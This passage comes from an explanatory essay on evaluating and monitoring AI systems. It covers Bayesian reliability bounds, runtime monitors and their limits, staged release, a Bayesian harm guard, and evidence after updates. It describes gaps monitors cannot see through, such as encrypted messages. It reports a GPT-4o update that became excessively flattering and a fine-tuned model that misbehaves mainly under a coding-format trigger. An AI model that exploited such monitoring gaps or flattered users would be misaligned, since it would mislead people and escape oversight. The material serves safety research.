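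The method is cautious only about the prior. It still relies on a model of how failures occur, usually one in which runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

The prior belief is hard to justify for language models. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. A developer of a new kind of model has few similar systems to look at.

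### Making developers state their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and defend them before outside experts. It names three assumptions for a model that already exists: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

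The second assumption is easy to get wrong. An evaluator who tests whether a model can write new malware may assume that the model would need this skill to break into a power company, but it might be able to talk an employee into revealing a password instead.

Forecasts about future models require more assumptions. For example, developers may plan to stop when a model shows an early sign of a dangerous ability. This works only if the sign always appears long enough before the ability for them to notice it and act. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify this assumption rigorously. They want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions, and they expect this justification to be much harder for risks from models acting on their own than for risks from people misusing them.

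A published assumption may still be false, but critics can look for evidence against it. A single model that fails the malware test and still breaks into a practice company would refute the assumption about malware. The rule for halting development is harder to apply because it depends on how much justification reviewers demand. Stating prior confidence as a number can help. If a developer claims 80% and a reviewer accepts only 50%, both can calculate how many more tests would make up the difference.

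### What a monitor can settle

After release, a developer can keep watching the model with a runtime monitor, a program that reads the events of a running system one by one and outputs "true", "false" or "undecided" for a given rule. The monitor receives the inputs that people send in real use, including those that no evaluator would have thought of. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines a monitor as giving a final verdict, "true" or "false", only when no continuation of the record of events could change it. A rule is *monitorable* if every finite record can be extended to one for which the monitor gives a final verdict.

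In computing, a *safety property* is a rule for which every violation shows up in some finite record, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. It needn't have anything to do with danger: "the program never prints a 7" is a safety property. This is the same idea as a refutable claim, or a closed set of records.

"No secret is ever sent" is one too, and it is monitorable. However long the system has gone without sending a secret, it could still send one, and the monitor would then output "false" permanently. If the system never sends one, the monitor outputs "undecided" forever.

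The rule "Every alarm is followed by a response, for ever" is not monitorable, meaning that a monitor can never give a verdict on it. Any finite record can continue with a response to every alarm, which makes the rule true, or with an alarm that nobody ever answers, which makes it false. A deadline of 60 seconds would turn the rule into a safety property, as it did for the rule about shutting down. Without a deadline, the monitor can still report the longest wait so far, counting any alarm still unanswered. This number never falls and never exceeds the true maximum. In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) study monitors that output numbers of this kind.

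Even if a rule is monitorable, the developer may never learn whether the model complies with it. "No secret is ever sent, and the crashes eventually stop" is monitorable because a leak at any time would show that the rule was broken. If no leak occurs, the monitor can never determine whether the crashes stop. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) prove in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that no monitor that avoids false verdicts can ever reach one on whether an event happens only finitely often. Henzinger and Saraç note that few rules remain if the monitor must reach a verdict on every run. A finite record must then be enough to establish either compliance or violation, as with "the first thousand messages contain no secret".

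These results assume that the monitor sees every relevant event. If a system encrypts its messages, a monitor that sees only the network traffic may be unable to tell whether a message contains a secret or a greeting, however long it watches. Bollig also describes systems in which a hidden error always leads to a visible sign, but with no limit on the delay. The monitor will eventually detect the error in such a system, but this could take years.

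### When the first failure is the catastrophe

A monitor can show that the claim "no secret is ever sent" is false only after a secret has been sent. Suppose a model fails once in 100 million uses and people use it a million times a day. The monitor will detect the first failure after about 100 days on average, and the developer can then try to fix the problem. That may be acceptable if the failure is a mistaken refund, but not if the model gives a working plan for a biological weapon to someone who will use it, because recording that failure does not prevent the disaster.

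Releasing a system in stages limits how much can go wrong before the developer knows more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new type will fly for decades without a catastrophic software failure, but at first regulators need confidence only in a small fleet over about six months. Those months of flying then support confidence in a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the idea to driverless cars, with conservative Bayesian bounds for each stage.

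Suppose an assessor can defend a 90% chance that the software has no catastrophic faults, and the system has completed some number of independent runs without a failure. In the worst case, any faults cause failures rarely enough for the system to have survived so far, but often enough for it to fail soon. Even then, the chance of completing the same number of runs again without a failure is at least 97.4%. It is at least 92.7% for ten times as many further runs, and 90.5% for a hundred times as many. Extending use in smaller steps therefore reduces the risk of each step, but a 2.6% risk is still far too high if one failure could kill thousands of people. Developers of language models also have no comparable basis for the 90% figure.

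A developer can also look for warning signs before a failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts. In the example with the halving exponents, the developer would see this probability climb from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ and could act before a harmful reply became likely. The developer would get no such warning of the phrase that always makes the model comply.

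Another approach is to judge each action before the system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that assigns probabilities to several theories of how the world works. For each proposed action, the guard multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses the chance of harm under that theory as its estimate. If the chance of harm is 0.1% under a theory with 90% probability and 50% under one with 10% probability, the products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so the guard uses the 50% estimate and blocks the action.

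Bengio and colleagues prove that there is almost surely a point after which this estimate is never below the true risk, provided that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, and that the guard gives the true theory some probability from the start. As with the bold evaluator, nobody can tell when the guard has passed this point. Before then, the estimate can be too low. If the theory that predicts a 50% risk is true but has a probability of only 0.1%, its product is 0.0005. The other theory's product is about 0.001, so the guard puts the risk at 0.1% and may let the action through.

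The guard's beliefs may never settle if the true theory isn't on its list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guard considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands heads 40% of the time. With probability one, the guard will swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

### What old evidence supports after a change

Test results apply to the whole system that produced them, not just to the model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, includes retrieved documents, filters and routing in that system. A change to any part of the system can make earlier evidence less relevant, and so can a change of users, even if the system stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Users who send four questions of the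 first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 84% of the time, and users with the opposite mix about 62%.

Updates remove even the ideal evaluator's guarantee. If a developer replaces the model after every million tests, testing can continue forever, but no version gets more than a million results, so the evaluator could be wrong about every version. A system that learns in use is even harder to test, because each test may change it. The evaluator can save a copy and run each test on a fresh duplicate, but the results then describe the saved copy, while the system in use keeps learning.

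A finding that a model has a capability is more likely to hold after some changes than a finding that it lacks one. If a model could break into a network without a search tool, it can usually still do so when given one, since it can ignore the tool. But if it couldn't break in without the tool, that finding may no longer hold once it has the tool. Fine-tuning can undermine both kinds of finding.

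For failure rates, old evidence is useful if the evaluator has reason to think that the new rate is no higher. If that were certain, any upper bound on the old rate would also apply to the new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an assessor who is only 90% sure. An unchanged driverless car has completed 1,000 traffic scenarios in winter and 200 in summer without a failure. The assessor is 80% sure for each season that the failure rate is at most 0.01% per scenario, and 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The question is whether the summer rate is at most 0.1%. This prior meets all the conditions:

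| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of 1,200 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 0.1% | 81.9% |
| 10% | Just above 0.1% | Just above 0.1% | 30.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.004% |

Multiplying the first column by the last and adding up the rows with an acceptable summer rate gives a confidence of 84.7%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst case of about 89.9%, which can't be right, because this prior satisfies their conditions and gives a lower confidence. Without the winter evidence, the worst case is 82.7%, so 1,000 winter passes add only two percentage points. About 160 more summer passes would add as much, and the researchers' own estimate is about 120.

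More winter driving doesn't always raise confidence. With 10,000 winter passes, the same prior gives a confidence of only about 76%. A very long winter record without failures is more likely to come from a car that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in this prior the car that never fails in winter is the one with the unacceptable summer rate. To get more out of the winter record, the assessor has to learn more about how the two seasons are related. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes a similar point about engineering in general, that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data.

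Repairs raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure is found and fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start again. The assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 passes. If run 1,000 fails, starting again would finish the test at run 5,602, but keeping the failure extends it to run 9,229. Assuming the repair changed nothing still isn't the worst case, because a repair can introduce new faults.

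Developers often rerun a fixed set of tests after an update, which catches only the changes those tests measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said that its pre-release tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, but that no test in the release process measured flattery.

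Such a gap can be large. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o partly on flawed code, and it misbehaved mostly when it had to format its answers like the coding examples. A developer who reran 200 standard questions after this update would have had at most a 55% chance of seeing a misaligned answer, compared with 99% for someone who asked 20 questions in the coding format.
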